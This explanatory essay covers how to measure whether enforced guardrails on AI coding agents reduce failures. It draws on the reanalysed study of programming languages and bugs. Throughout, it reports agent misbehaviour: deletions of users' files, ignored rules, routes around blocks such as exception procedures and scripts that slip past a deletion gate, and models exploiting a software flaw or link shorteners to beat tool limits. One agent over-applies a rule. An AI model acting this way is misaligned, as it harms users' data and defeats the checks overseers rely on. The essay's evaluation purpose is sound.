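# Measuring whether structural guardrails reduce AI agent failures

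## What structural guardrails are and what it means for one to work

A structural guardrail is a limit or check that software enforces on an AI agent, whether or not the agent's model complies. Type checkers, sandboxes, permission gates and test suites can all serve as guardrails. Teams add them because agents now edit code, run commands and delete files with little supervision, and some of that work goes wrong. Watching a guardrail operate isn't enough to show that it reduces failures, because it can do exactly what its designers intended without making failures less common.

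### Agents, harnesses and guardrails

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, for instance to run a command or edit a file. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model can output a request to call a tool but needs a harness to execute it. The harness, which is the software around the model, supplies the tools, feeds back results and enforces limits. Hugging Face uses a separate word, scaffolding, for the prompts and tool descriptions, whereas *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) counts everything except the model as harness and distinguishes an outer layer that users build for their own codebase. Many guardrails are in that outer layer.

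A type checker is a program that rejects code whose operations do not fit the declared or inferred kinds of data. *Opera* (2026), a paper about a critic that comments on coding agents' work, gives a typical example. An agent working on an email client had to write a function that accepted any text string, and it passed that string to a lookup that took only a fixed set of mailbox labels. The type checker reported the wrongly typed argument, but the agent fixed a different error printed beside it, went on to search another file, and left this one unfixed until the critic pointed it out. A type checker is therefore a structural guardrail only if the harness refuses code that fails the check, rather than letting the agent read the error and move on.

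A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and commands an agent can reach. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes what can happen without one. The agent was supposed to rebuild a test environment that contained junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. In a sandbox that held only a copy of the test environment, the agent could not have reached the live files through the junctions. A cruder rule that permits any deletion whose path starts with the test folder's name could well have allowed these deletions, because a path that runs through a junction also starts with that name.

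A permission gate is a rule, classifier or person that allows or blocks an action before it runs. According to a Reddit user's account, retold in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the user asked for a backup, and the agent mistook the user's profile folder for a misplaced copy and deleted everything in it. A gate that refused recursive deletions outside the project folder would have stopped the command.

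A verifier accepts or rejects an agent's output or proposed action. It may be a test suite, a proof checker or a simple rule. It can stop regressions, for example, where a patch breaks something that used to work. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a compiler-based tensor framework, between 16.1% and 36.7% of applied patches broke at least one existing test, depending on the model. A verifier that reruns the existing tests and rejects any patch that breaks one would have caught all of these. Agents are bad at verifying their own work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models whether finished implementations were correct, and the models were right 53% of the time.

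### Written instructions

Many teams rely instead on an advisory guardrail, a written instruction that the model may or may not follow, usually in a rules file at the top of a code repository. As Columbia DAPLab puts it, "These files just add text – they are not enforced." *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from such files against the changes that agents had made in public repositories. It found mean compliance of 59.8%, with a sharp split between instructions that agents always followed and instructions they never followed.

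Ignorance of the rule explains few of these failures. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule violations in simulated office work, the text of the rule had appeared in front of the agent in 99.1% of 1,016 violations of documented rules. In a closer examination of a smaller sample, the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before acting in 87 of 98 cases.

Agents can also do worse by following written rules. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and scored their work with tests the agents could not read. One agent, Codex CLI, strictly applied a line about guarding against repeated requests, extending it to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned. Its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The tests followed Dhuri's own reading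 of that line, and Codex CLI's stricter reading was defensible. But the same text led to quite different behaviour in different agents, and a team that relies on the text cannot rule that out.

### Enforcing a rule and reducing harm

Saying that a guardrail works can mean three things. Enforcement means that the guardrail prevents everything its rule forbids. Targeted reduction means that the failures the rule targets happen less often than they would without the guardrail. Net reduction means that harm falls overall, after counting displaced failures and benign loss. Displaced failures are those that reappear in another form or by another route. Benign loss is legitimate work that the guardrail blocks, worsens or leads an agent to abandon. Enforcement, targeted reduction and net reduction are separate claims, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

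In an invented example, a harness rejects any patch that fails the type checker, and a team tests this rule on 100 tasks. Without the rule, 12 patches crash in use because of a wrongly typed value. With the rule, every accepted patch passes the checker, so enforcement is perfect. But common type checkers let a programmer silence an error with a comment on the offending line, and the agent does this in those 12 tasks, so the programs still crash. Six other runs that would have succeeded without the rule use up their budget on old type errors elsewhere in the codebase and deliver nothing. The rule therefore leaves targeted failures at 12 and raises total failures from 12 to 18. A dashboard that counted only rejected patches would still make the guardrail look active and successful.

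Dhuri's study also included a real gate, which stood between the agents and a mock web service and blocked a fixed list of forbidden requests. Agents tried to make such requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped all 11 requests. This shows that the gate enforced boundaries that someone could write down in advance, but not how many forbidden requests it prevented. Measuring that would have required the same runs without the gate, but an error in the run script left it on in all runs with the rules file and all runs with no file. The only runs without the gate used a third, neutral file, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs. The gate probably prevented some forbidden requests, but the two groups of runs differed in the file as well as in the gate, so the size of its effect is unknown.

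Displacement is easy to miss because few studies look for it and evaluations rarely record attempted violations. A blocked agent may try other tools or an unguarded route, as *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. In the 178 closely examined runs of *Unfinished-Bench*, the most common path to a violation was an example of displacement. The agent found the normal route blocked and used a procedure meant for exceptions in 52 of those runs.

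A check can reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the last. In one condition, an outside check reported "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair. The share of chains that ended in a fully working state rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, but the share in which a previously passing test broke along the way also rose, by 3 to 9 points. A team that releases only the final state would probably consider that a net gain, but a team that releases after every request might not, because its users would encounter the extra breakages before any later repair.

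To assess whether guardrails reduce failures on net, a study has to measure at least task completion and policy violations. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) runs each of its benchmarks with and without enforced guardrails and records both policy violations and the share of tasks the agent completes on the first try.

### The treatment effect

Targeted reduction and net reduction both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians write this comparison in terms of potential outcomes. Suppose a run of an agent scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Y(1) is the score the run would get with the guardrail on, and Y(0) is the score it would get with the guardrail off. The treatment effect for that run is Y(1) − Y(0). A value of −1 means that the guardrail prevented a failure, 0 means that it made no difference, and +1 means that it caused a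 failure.

Here are five imaginary runs with both potential outcomes filled in.

| Run | Y(0), guardrail off | Y(1), guardrail on | Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The guardrail cuts the failure rate from 60% to 40%, an average treatment effect of −0.2, even though it causes run E to fail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the term "average treatment effect" does not imply improvement, whereas "uplift" does.

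No one can observe such a table, because once run A starts with the guardrail on, its Y(0) belongs to a run that never happens. Repeating the task with the guardrail off does not recover the missing number, because the repeat is a new run with its own pair of potential outcomes. An agent's runs differ even on an identical task. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, attributes this variation to the random sampling of the model's output, the servers and the environment.

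What rescues the exercise is a piece of arithmetic. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over all the runs of interest. The two terms on the right can come from different runs. An experimenter can estimate the failure rate with the guardrail from one set and the failure rate without it from another, and never needs both outcomes for any single run. The price is that the answer describes an average, which may conceal a good deal. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomly chose which of an agent's proposed tool calls to review before execution. Review raised task success for several kinds of order handling in a simulated shop, while on a second benchmark its estimated effect varied with the agent and the capability under test.

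### Random assignment, confounding and selection

One set of runs can fairly stand in for another only if the two are alike apart from the guardrail. Each set is an arm of the experiment, and the standard way to make the arms comparable is to assign runs to them at random. Random assignment doesn't depend on how hard a task is, how vague its instructions are, or anything else that affects failure. Hard tasks therefore make up roughly the same proportion of each arm, and the match improves as the number of runs grows. The same is true of factors that nobody recorded.

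Outside experiments, people decide where guardrails go, and they have reasons. Suppose a team switches its sandbox on only for risky jobs. Those jobs would fail 30% of the time without it and fail 20% of the time with it, while routine jobs, which run without a sandbox, fail 5% of the time. The team's records show 20% failures with the sandbox and 5% without. It looks as though the sandbox quadruples the failure rate, when in fact it cuts failures by a third. Riskiness is the confounder here: a factor that influences both whether a guardrail is in use and how often failures occur. The distortion has an exact form:

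observed difference = effect on the guarded jobs + difference the two groups would have shown anyway

In percentage points, that is 15 = −10 + 25. Random assignment makes the last term zero on average. Without it, the result depends on how well the analyst can estimate that term, and the choice of model can matter a great deal. Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2023), in *Towards Causal Analysis of Empirical Software Engineering Data*, got nearly opposite results about programming languages from causal and purely correlational analyses of the same contest data.

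A selection effect is a distortion caused by which teams, tasks, runs or incidents enter the data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found one when measuring how much AI tools speed up software developers. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR concluded that their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low. Randomising the remaining developers' tasks could not correct for this.

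Sorting runs by what the agent did can create a selection problem. For example, a comparison of runs in which the agent called an optional type checker with runs in which it did not is biased if the agent calls the checker mostly on hard tasks, or mostly when the work is already going well. Zhang finds that the same comparison for optional skills, which are packaged instructions an agent can load, does not measure a causal effect. The sound comparison is between runs in which the checker was available and runs in which it was not.

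### Why agents suit experiments

Guardrails are easier to test on agents than on human programmers, because an agent can start every run from an identical saved copy of the files, with no memory of earlier attempts. A person who has solved a task with a type checker remembers it and can't attempt it afresh without one. People also have to be paid, and they can refuse. METR cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50 and suspects that this drove away some participants. Cuadron and Gupta sealed each of their 280 chains into an offline image with frozen software dependencies and ran ten models through every chain eight times, for a total of 22,400 attempts. Dhuri, working alone, collected 348 valid task sequences in under 14 hours.

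The experimenter can also remove one component and leave everything else unchanged, which is called ablation. Removing a type checker may take a single setting with an agent, whereas with a human team it usually means changing the language, the tools and perhaps the people.

When runs with and without a guardrail are compared, they must not affect one another, as they would if two agents wrote to the same database. Sawarni and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. The model must also be the same in every arm, and a product's default can differ from the version an experimenter planned to test, as happened with Codex CLI in Dhuri's study. Switching off a guardrail may also change what the model reads, in addition to what it is allowed to do. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, the guardrails added parameters to 6 of 16 tools in one benchmark and 6 of 8 in another. If the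 model can see such additions, a change in the failure rate could come from them or from the enforcement.

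## Learning from the dispute over programming languages and defects

Long before anyone put guardrails around agents, programmers argued about whether stricter programming languages lead to fewer defects. A statically typed language, such as Haskell or Java, checks types before a program runs, while a dynamically typed language, such as Python or Ruby, checks them while it runs. Static typing is in effect a structural guardrail for human programmers. In 2014, researchers used the public records of hundreds of software projects to test whether such features are associated with fewer bugs. Many others cited their findings, but five years later a second team reanalysed the data and rejected most of those findings.

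### The original study

Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014), in *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, collected 729 projects from GitHub, a site that hosts code and its change history. They chose popular projects in each of 17 languages and dropped those with little history. The projects contained about 1.5 million commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with a short message describing it.

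No one had recorded which commits fixed bugs, so the researchers searched the commit messages for nine words: error, bug, fix, issue, mistake, incorrect, fault, defect and flaw. About 566,000 commits matched, and the researchers used the number of matches in each project to measure its defects.

A raw comparison of these counts would mostly show which projects were busiest. Ray and colleagues therefore used negative binomial regression, which relates a count to several factors at once:

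fixes_i ~ NegativeBinomial(μ_i, θ)

log μ_i = β₀ + β₁ log(commits_i) + β₂ log(age_i) + β₃ log(size_i) + β₄ log(developers_i) + λ_language

Each observation i is one language within one project, so a project in three languages supplies three observations. μ is the expected number of bug fixes. The β terms adjust μ for the project's age, size, and numbers of commits and developers, and λ is the remaining difference between the language and the average across languages. The negative binomial distribution suits counts that vary widely, because its variance, μ + μ²/θ, can be far larger than its mean.

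Since the model uses logarithms, e^λ multiplies the expected number of bug fixes. C++ had a λ of 0.23, and e^0.23 is 1.26, so a project with four bug fixes in an average language would have about five in C++. In Haskell, which had a λ of −0.23, it would have about three.

C, C++, Objective-C, JavaScript, PHP and Python had more bug fixes than average, and TypeScript, Clojure, Haskell, Ruby and Scala had fewer, all by more than chance would readily explain. Ray and colleagues described these differences as small associations. They warned in their abstract that the cause might be something other than the languages, such as the personalities of people who like strict functional languages.

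How small the effects were depends on how they are measured. Language accounted for less than 1% of the deviance, a measure of the variation to be explained. But the number of commits accounted for nearly all the rest, because busier projects have more fixes. After adjusting for commits, language accounted for about 16% of the remaining deviance, more than project age, size and number of developers combined. A difference between five fixes and three would matter to most teams if the language caused it.

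*A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github* (Ray, Posnett and colleagues, 2017) republished the work with nine associations instead of eleven. The two that dropped out were for JavaScript and TypeScript.

### Checking the data

Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, obtained the 2014 data and first tried to repeat the analysis unchanged. Their language coefficients were close to the originals. All eleven again had p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold, although Berger and colleagues counted only ten because they held PHP to a stricter one. (A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the language were no different from average.) They also found that the original code mixed natural and base-10 logarithms, which inflated the coefficient for commits from about 1 to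 2.26 but barely changed those for languages, and they found more serious problems in the data.

TypeScript had the strongest association in the 2014 study, with about a third fewer bug fixes than average. But the original team had identified languages by file extension, and TypeScript's extension, .ts, is also used for files that hold translations of a program's text into other human languages. The first "TypeScript" commit dated from 2003, years before the language existed. Only 16 of the 41 projects labelled TypeScript contained any, and the three largest of those held declarations with no code to run. As Wayne recounts in *This is How Science Happens*, the writer Dan Luu noticed in 2014 that the study's three leading examples of TypeScript were C++ programs. With the corrected files of the 2017 version, TypeScript's coefficient went from −0.43 to 0.15 and was no longer distinguishable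 from zero. Berger and colleagues removed TypeScript altogether.

A different problem was that bugs in the C++ code of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, were counted as JavaScript bugs. V8 is mostly C++, but the data contained only 7 of its C++ commits and 2,907 of its JavaScript commits. Berger and colleagues inspected the JavaScript commits and found regression tests, small programs that developers add to make sure an old bug does not return, for bugs that had been in the C++ code.

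The study also counted some commits more than once, because people often start a project by copying another, and the copy keeps the original's history. Eighteen of the projects were related to bitcoin in this way, so a single repair could count many times. Duplicates made up 1.86% of all commits, and *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (Ray, Devanbu and Filkov, 2019) replied that so few were very unlikely to affect the results. But *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (Berger, Maj and colleagues, 2019) showed that the duplicates were concentrated in a few languages and accounted for 9% of C++ commits and nearly 15% of Scala's. An error that looks negligible overall can therefore be large in one of the groups being compared.

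About a fifth of the commits were missing, including 80% of those for Perl. Ray and colleagues explained that they had counted only files with each language's primary extension, which for Perl is .pl, while a few large projects kept most of their Perl code in .pm files. They saw no reason to suspect bias, but excluding files by extension does not leave a random sample. The data also lacked C and C++ header files, which often contain working code. Berger and colleagues could not repair these gaps because they did not have the program that had labelled the commits.

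### Bug fixes found by keyword

The keyword search matched strings of letters anywhere in a commit message. It counted "Add lazyness to infix operators" as a bug fix because "infix" contains "fix", and it also counted a commit that only changed tabs to spaces. To estimate how often this happened, Berger and colleagues drew 400 commits from 20 projects, half of them labelled as bug fixes, and recruited ten professional developers to judge them. Three developers judged each commit, and the majority decided. By their count, 36% of the labelled fixes were false positives, and 11% of the other commits were bug fixes that the search had missed. If those rates held throughout the cleaned data, about 186,000 of the 518,000 labelled fixes would be false positives, and about 97,000 real fixes would be missing.

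Ray and colleagues doubted the 36% false-positive rate. They looked at 12 commits that they took to be among the alleged false positives and judged 10 of them to be real bug fixes. Wayne, who openly sides with the replicators, looked up the listed commits for *Science Turf War* (2019), in his newsletter Computer Things. He found that the developers had also marked all but one of them as real fixes, so the commits were no evidence against the estimate. Ray and colleagues also cited an accuracy of 84%, but that figure measured how well they had sorted known bug fixes into types. Berger and colleagues then reviewed the 71 false positives, out of 197 labelled fixes, and disagreed with the developers about six. Reclassifying all six would still leave a rate of 33%.

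Errors of this kind do more damage when some projects have more of them than others. In one collection of PHP teaching examples, 80% of the commits labelled as fixes were not fixes, compared with 10% in a more structured project. In another project, the developers wrote that they "closed" issues rather than "fixed" them, and the search missed far more fixes there than elsewhere. Differences in how developers write commit messages can therefore look like differences in code quality. Reading every commit by hand would avoid this, but Berger and colleagues estimate that each takes two minutes, so 1.4 million commits would take about 47,000 hours.

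Even if every bug were labeled correctly, the count would include only those someone had noticed. The Shape of Code's *A study, a replication, and a rebuttal* (2019) objects that the number of reported defects depends on how many people use a program. Better detection also raises that number, so a check that exposes failures can make a project look worse. For example, Go comes with a tool that finds race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of parallel operations. Race conditions made up 92% of the concurrency bugs fixed in Go and 41% of those fixed in C++, and Ray and colleagues think the tool is the likely reason.

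### How many associations remain

The 2014 study tested 16 language coefficients at once, since the seventeenth follows from the others. If no language really differed from the average, each test would still have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. Berger and colleagues therefore applied two corrections. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. The false discovery rate correction is less strict and limits the proportion of false alarms among the results that pass.

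Their last step allowed for the unreliable labels. It used a bootstrap, a method that repeats an analysis on many artificial datasets to see how much the answer varies. For each dataset, the team drew projects at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and then replaced each project's number of bug fixes with a random number:

fixes* = Binomial(fixes, 0.64) + Binomial(commits − fixes, 0.11)

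In the first term, each labelled fix remains a fix with a probability of 64%. In the second, each other commit becomes a fix with a probability of 11%. The team fitted the regression to the new numbers and repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times.

The table follows the eleven languages through these steps. The p-values come from the cleaned data, before and after correction.

| Language | 2014 coefficient | p, uncorrected | p, false discovery rate | p, Bonferroni | Bootstrap coefficient | Significant in bootstrap |
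|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 0.23 | <0.001 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Objective-C | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.10 | No |
| C | 0.15 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.118 | 0.08 | No |
| PHP | 0.15 | 0.039 | 0.075 | 0.629 | 0.07 | No |
| Python | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.673 | 0.06 | No |
| JavaScript | 0.06 | 0.219 | 0.292 | 1 | 0.03 | No |
| Ruby | −0.15 | <0.05 | <0.01 | 0.017 | −0.08 | Yes |
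| Haskell | −0.23 | <0.001 | <0.01 | <0.01 | −0.12 | Yes |
| Scala | −0.28 | <0.001 | <0.01 | <0.01 | −0.13 | No |
| Clojure | −0.29 | <0.001 | <0.01 | <0.01 | −0.15 | Yes |
| TypeScript | −0.43 | removed | removed | removed | removed | removed |

Four associations remain at the end, with C++ linked to more bug fixes and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby to fewer. With the Bonferroni correction, Scala passes the 0.01 threshold that Berger and colleagues chose and Ruby does not, but the bootstrap reverses both results.

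The count also depends heavily on the significance threshold. At 0.05, nine languages remain significant after the cleaning, seven after the milder correction and five after Bonferroni. At 0.01, five remain after the milder correction and four after Bonferroni. Berger and colleagues write that cleaning alone eliminated six of the eleven claims, but their table supports that only at a stricter threshold than the original study used, as Ray and colleagues pointed out.

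A weakness of the bootstrap is that it assumes the same 36% and 11% error rates in every project, which causes part of the shrinkage in the coefficients. For example, if two projects have 100 commits each, with 40 labelled fixes in one and 10 in the other, the random replacement leaves them with about 32 and 16 on average, so a fourfold difference becomes twofold. If the search instead caught the same share of real fixes in every project and wrongly flagged the same share of other commits, the labels would understate the differences between projects, and a correction would have to enlarge them. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed fairly uniform errors and that nothing guarantees this.

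They also tested whether the surviving differences matter in practice by comparing the two extremes, C++ and Clojure, for projects of typical age, size and number of developers. The prediction intervals, which show where the number of bug fixes in a single future project would plausibly fall, overlapped substantially, so a project's language gives little indication of how many it will have. On average, though, the coefficients from the cleaned data imply 72% more bug fixes in C++ than in comparable Clojure projects, and those from the bootstrap imply 36% more. The average matters to anyone who runs an agent thousands of times, so a guardrail could be well worth having for them even if prediction intervals for single runs overlapped.

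### Where the two teams disagreed

Ray and colleagues maintained that the reanalysis had largely confirmed their original work. They have a point about the estimates. The cleaned data gave C a coefficient of 0.11, the same as in the 2017 version, and Clojure −0.31 instead of −0.30. Of the nine associations in the 2017 version, seven remained significant under the milder correction, and the other two, PHP and Python, narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold. Ray and colleagues considered Bonferroni far too strict and noted that Berger's own co-author, a statistician, usually preferred the milder method. They also noted that both teams had concluded that the effects were small and might not be real.

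But both sets of estimates come from the same projects and keyword labels, so their agreement shows only that the calculation is stable. The estimates would agree just as closely if the labels measured how developers write commit messages instead of defects.

Ray and colleagues argued that no study can control for every confounder, and that refusing to do empirical work for that reason only preserves ignorance. Berger and colleagues agreed that no one can capture every source of bias but thought researchers should try to address the ones they can. One was the difference in project size between languages. The 25 Perl projects averaged 194 commits and the 82 C projects averaged 5,451, yet the regression assumed that bug fixes grow with project size in the same way in every language. If they don't, the language coefficients include part of the effect of size.

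Berger and colleagues also argued that the four remaining associations form no intelligible pattern. Of Haskell, Clojure and Ruby, only Haskell is statically typed. Haskell and Clojure are functional languages, which build programs mainly from functions in the mathematical sense, but Ruby is not.

The sharpest exchange was about causation. Ray and colleagues insisted that they had written only about associations and were not responsible for how others read their work. Their replicators had reviewed 119 papers that cited the 2014 study. Most mentioned it in passing or for its methods. Among those that discussed the results, 4 described an association and 26 implied causation. The original papers had encouraged a causal reading, since the conclusion of the 2017 version included the claim "that static typing is better than dynamic".

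### How unrelated bugs dilute an effect

A language can prevent only bugs that depend on it. Passing the wrong kind of data to a function may be one of these, but setting the wrong network port is not. In two projects that Berger and colleagues examined, only about 5% of the bugs were related to the language. Ray and colleagues did not challenge this point, although it limits what researchers can learn from any count of all bugs.

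If a guardrail targets a share s of all failures and cuts those by a proportion r, total failures fall by s × r. When s is 5%, a language that halved the bugs it could affect would reduce the total by 2.5%. One that eliminated them would reduce it by 5%, a coefficient of about −0.05. But most of the language coefficients in the 2014 study had standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) between 0.03 and 0.06, so the regression could hardly have detected even a language that eliminated all these bugs.

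The same arithmetic casts doubt on the associations that did appear. Haskell's coefficient of −0.23 means about 20% fewer bug fixes than average. If only 5% of bugs were related to the language, most of that difference would have to come from something else, such as who uses Haskell and what they build with it. However, the 5% figure comes from only two projects, and the share must vary between projects.

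The difference between languages can be much larger when only a relevant kind of bug is counted. C programmers manage memory themselves, so they can make mistakes that other languages rule out. In the 2014 study, C had 16% more bug fixes of all kinds than average but about six times as many fixes for memory errors, which made up only 5.4% of the total. Those figures are uncertain too, because they rely on keywords, and Berger and colleagues found fewer than half as many memory bugs in the data as the paper had reported. Still, they accepted that a causal link is understandable here, because memory errors depend on particular language features.

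### A more flexible model

Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2021), in *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*, reanalysed the original data without cleaning them. A Bayesian analysis gives a range of plausible values for each quantity and a probability for each part of the range. Researchers can then use the fitted model to simulate particular situations. The team compared three models. The second resembled the regressions that the other two teams had used. The third gave each language its own relation between bugs and commits, size, age and developers, so it no longer assumed that small Perl projects and huge C projects followed the same relation. It also gave each project its own term to account for peculiarities such as how its developers report bugs. The third model was much better at predicting data that had not been used to fit it.

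The analysis by Furia and colleagues produced no stable ranking of languages. In simulated projects of most sizes, C++ was the most or second most defect-prone language, but in the largest it did better than average. Objective-C was among the worst except in small projects, where it was among the best. For every language except TypeScript, whose data were unreliable, the 95% interval for the language's separate term included zero. The model could still compare two languages under stated conditions. For a project with 30 developers over two years, it predicted fewer bugs in Ruby than in Python. They concluded that, at least in these data, the question of which languages are more defect-prone has no simple, generally valid answer.

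One reason is that 64% of the projects in the data appear in only one language. These projects can't be used to compare languages within the same team and task, so it is hard to separate the effect of the language from everything else about the project. The same three researchers used programming-contest data for their later causal analysis. An experiment on agents can supply the missing comparison directly.

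### What the failed reanalysis leaves open

None of this proves that languages have no effect on defects. Java, for example, had a coefficient of −0.01 in 2014, with a standard error of 0.04. The 95% interval runs from about 8% fewer bug fixes than average to 7% more. It includes both zero and the 5% reduction that would follow if language-related bugs were 5% of the total and Java prevented all of them. A finding of no significant difference is therefore consistent with a guardrail that prevents all the bugs it targets, as well as with one that prevents none.

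Dilution and many kinds of labelling error push an estimate towards zero, so a real but narrow effect could easily produce a result like this. Confounding can push the estimate in either direction. Berger and colleagues argued that nobody could establish a causal link from these data, and they doubted that data scraped from GitHub could ever answer the question. They did not claim that language makes no difference. Controlled experiments on type systems are separate evidence, and this dispute does not settle what they show.

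### Errors that a guardrail study could repeat

Searching an agent's logs for words such as "error" would be at least as risky as searching commit messages. If the agent works with a type checker, that word appears in the logs every time the checker rejects its code, even if the agent then fixes the code and succeeds. The search would find more "failures" with the checker than without it.

A study can also misidentify which runs had a guardrail, because a repository may contain a configuration file for a type checker that the harness never enforces. Ray and colleagues noticed something similar in TypeScript projects, where developers gave about half of the variables the type "any", which largely exempts them from checking. Sorting repositories by their configuration files would put unguarded runs in the guarded group, much as sorting files by extension misclassified translation files as TypeScript.

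The V8 mistake could recur wherever a failure appears far from its source. If an agent makes a bad edit in one step and a deployment tool crashes ten steps later because of it, a log that groups failures by tool will list the crash under the deployment tool. It will then seem that a guardrail on edits could not have prevented the failure.

Retries can distort the data as the bitcoin copies did. Suppose a harness starts a new run whenever a verifier rejects a patch. One difficult task may then produce five failed runs with the verifier and only one without it, and an analyst who counts runs will conclude that the verifier causes failures. Lost runs can instead make a guardrail look better than it is. If a guardrail makes more runs time out, and the analyst discards runs with incomplete logs, the comparison will omit some of the timeouts the guardrail caused.

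A team that tests four guardrails against four kinds of failure runs 16 tests. If the tests are independent and none of the guardrails works, the team has the same 56% chance of at least one false alarm. If it also waits for the results before choosing a threshold and a correction, it can pick how many successes to report. In the language data, the count ranged from four to nine depending on those choices.

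A guardrail can work and still barely change the overall failure rate. If 20% of runs fail and one failure in 50 is a destructive deletion, a sandbox that prevents every such deletion lowers the failure rate only to 19.6%. A study that measured only this rate would probably find no effect, even though the deletions might be the failures the team most wanted to stop.

Finally, a team can withhold its data. According to Wayne, the errors in the 2014 study persisted for so long because outsiders could not see the data. Luu could spot the projects misclassified as TypeScript because the paper printed their names, but Berger and colleagues found the duplicated commits and false bug fixes only after requesting the files, which took more than six months to check. For a guardrail study, the equivalent files are the logs of every run, the label given to each failure and the scripts that computed the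 results from them.

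## Defining a failure and counting it fairly

Both sides in the dispute over programming languages relied on records made for other purposes, and by one estimate 36% of the commits labelled as bug fixes fixed no bug. Anyone who tests a guardrail on agents can do better by writing down what will count as a failure before the runs begin. The definition needs some care, because a guardrail can change how many failures people notice as well as how many occur.

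### Writing down the outcome

A usable definition names the class of failure, the unit to count, the degrees of severity, and the person or program that decides.

The failures counted should be ones the guardrail could plausibly prevent. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, tested a set of instructions for coding agents. They called a run abnormal if any action went beyond the task, damaged the repository or its environment, mishandled an error, or led to a report that the evidence did not support. This broad definition suits instructions that cover all of these failures. In a test of a sandbox, it would dilute the measured effect by including failures that a sandbox cannot prevent, such as false claims in a final report.

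A class can also be too narrow. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts Claude models' unwanted behaviour into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get round the limits of a web-fetching tool. A team that counted only sandbox escapes could miss most of these.

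Failures can be counted per action, per run, per task or per hour of operation, and the choice of unit can determine the result. Suppose agents complete 10 forbidden actions in total over 100 runs of 10 actions each. With a gate in place, they take 20 actions per run, many of them retries, and still complete 10 forbidden ones. The failure rate per action has halved even though the rate per run is the same. In Dai and Wang's experiment, the average number of tool calls rose from 21.8 to 22.7 with the instructions, so a rate per call would have fallen by about 4% even if the instructions had prevented nothing. The task is usually the safest unit because a guardrail cannot change how many tasks there are.

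Without a severity scale, a stray edit to a comment counts as much as the loss of a database. Three levels may be enough: damage that version control can undo, damage that someone has to repair by hand, and damage that no one can repair. Anthropic similarly judges the October cases to be much less severe than the break-ins it had reported from misconfigured security tests. A team that sets its scale after seeing the results can rate awkward cases as less severe.

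A program should decide whether a run failed wherever it can, and people should judge the rest without knowing which arm of the experiment a run came from. For a sandbox, a task might count as failed if any file outside the project folder, other than a fixed list of system logs, differs from its starting copy when the agent stops or runs out of time. A script would compare the files. Two reviewers who do not know whether the sandbox was on would grade the severity of each difference, and a third would settle disagreements. The team would report tasks with no readable final state separately for each arm instead of dropping them.

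### Attempts, blocks, completed actions and damage

An agent attempts a forbidden action when it issues the command. The guardrail may block the command before it runs. If the command runs, the action is complete, and it does damage if it leaves something of value worse off. In an invented example, a team runs 1,000 tasks with a gate on deletions outside the project folder and the same 1,000 tasks without it.

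| | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an attempted deletion | 30 | 30 |
| Deletions blocked | 0 | 90 |
| Tasks with a completed deletion | 30 | 5 |
| Tasks with damage | 12 | 2 |

The gate blocked 90 deletions but prevented damage in only 10 tasks. Agents retried blocked deletions, so each task with an attempt had three blocks on average. In five tasks, the agent bypassed the gate with a script that the gate did not inspect. With the gate off, agents completed deletions in 30 tasks, but in 18 of those they removed only temporary files that nobody missed.

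Prevention appears as a difference between the two columns. The number of blocked requests cannot show it, because the arm without the gate never blocks any. That number also rises for bad reasons, such as a rule so broad that the gate blocks harmless actions, or an unclear error message that sets off retries. Dhuri's gate blocked 11 requests, but they came from only five steps. A falling number is also ambiguous, since agents may have stopped trying or may have found a route that avoids the gate.

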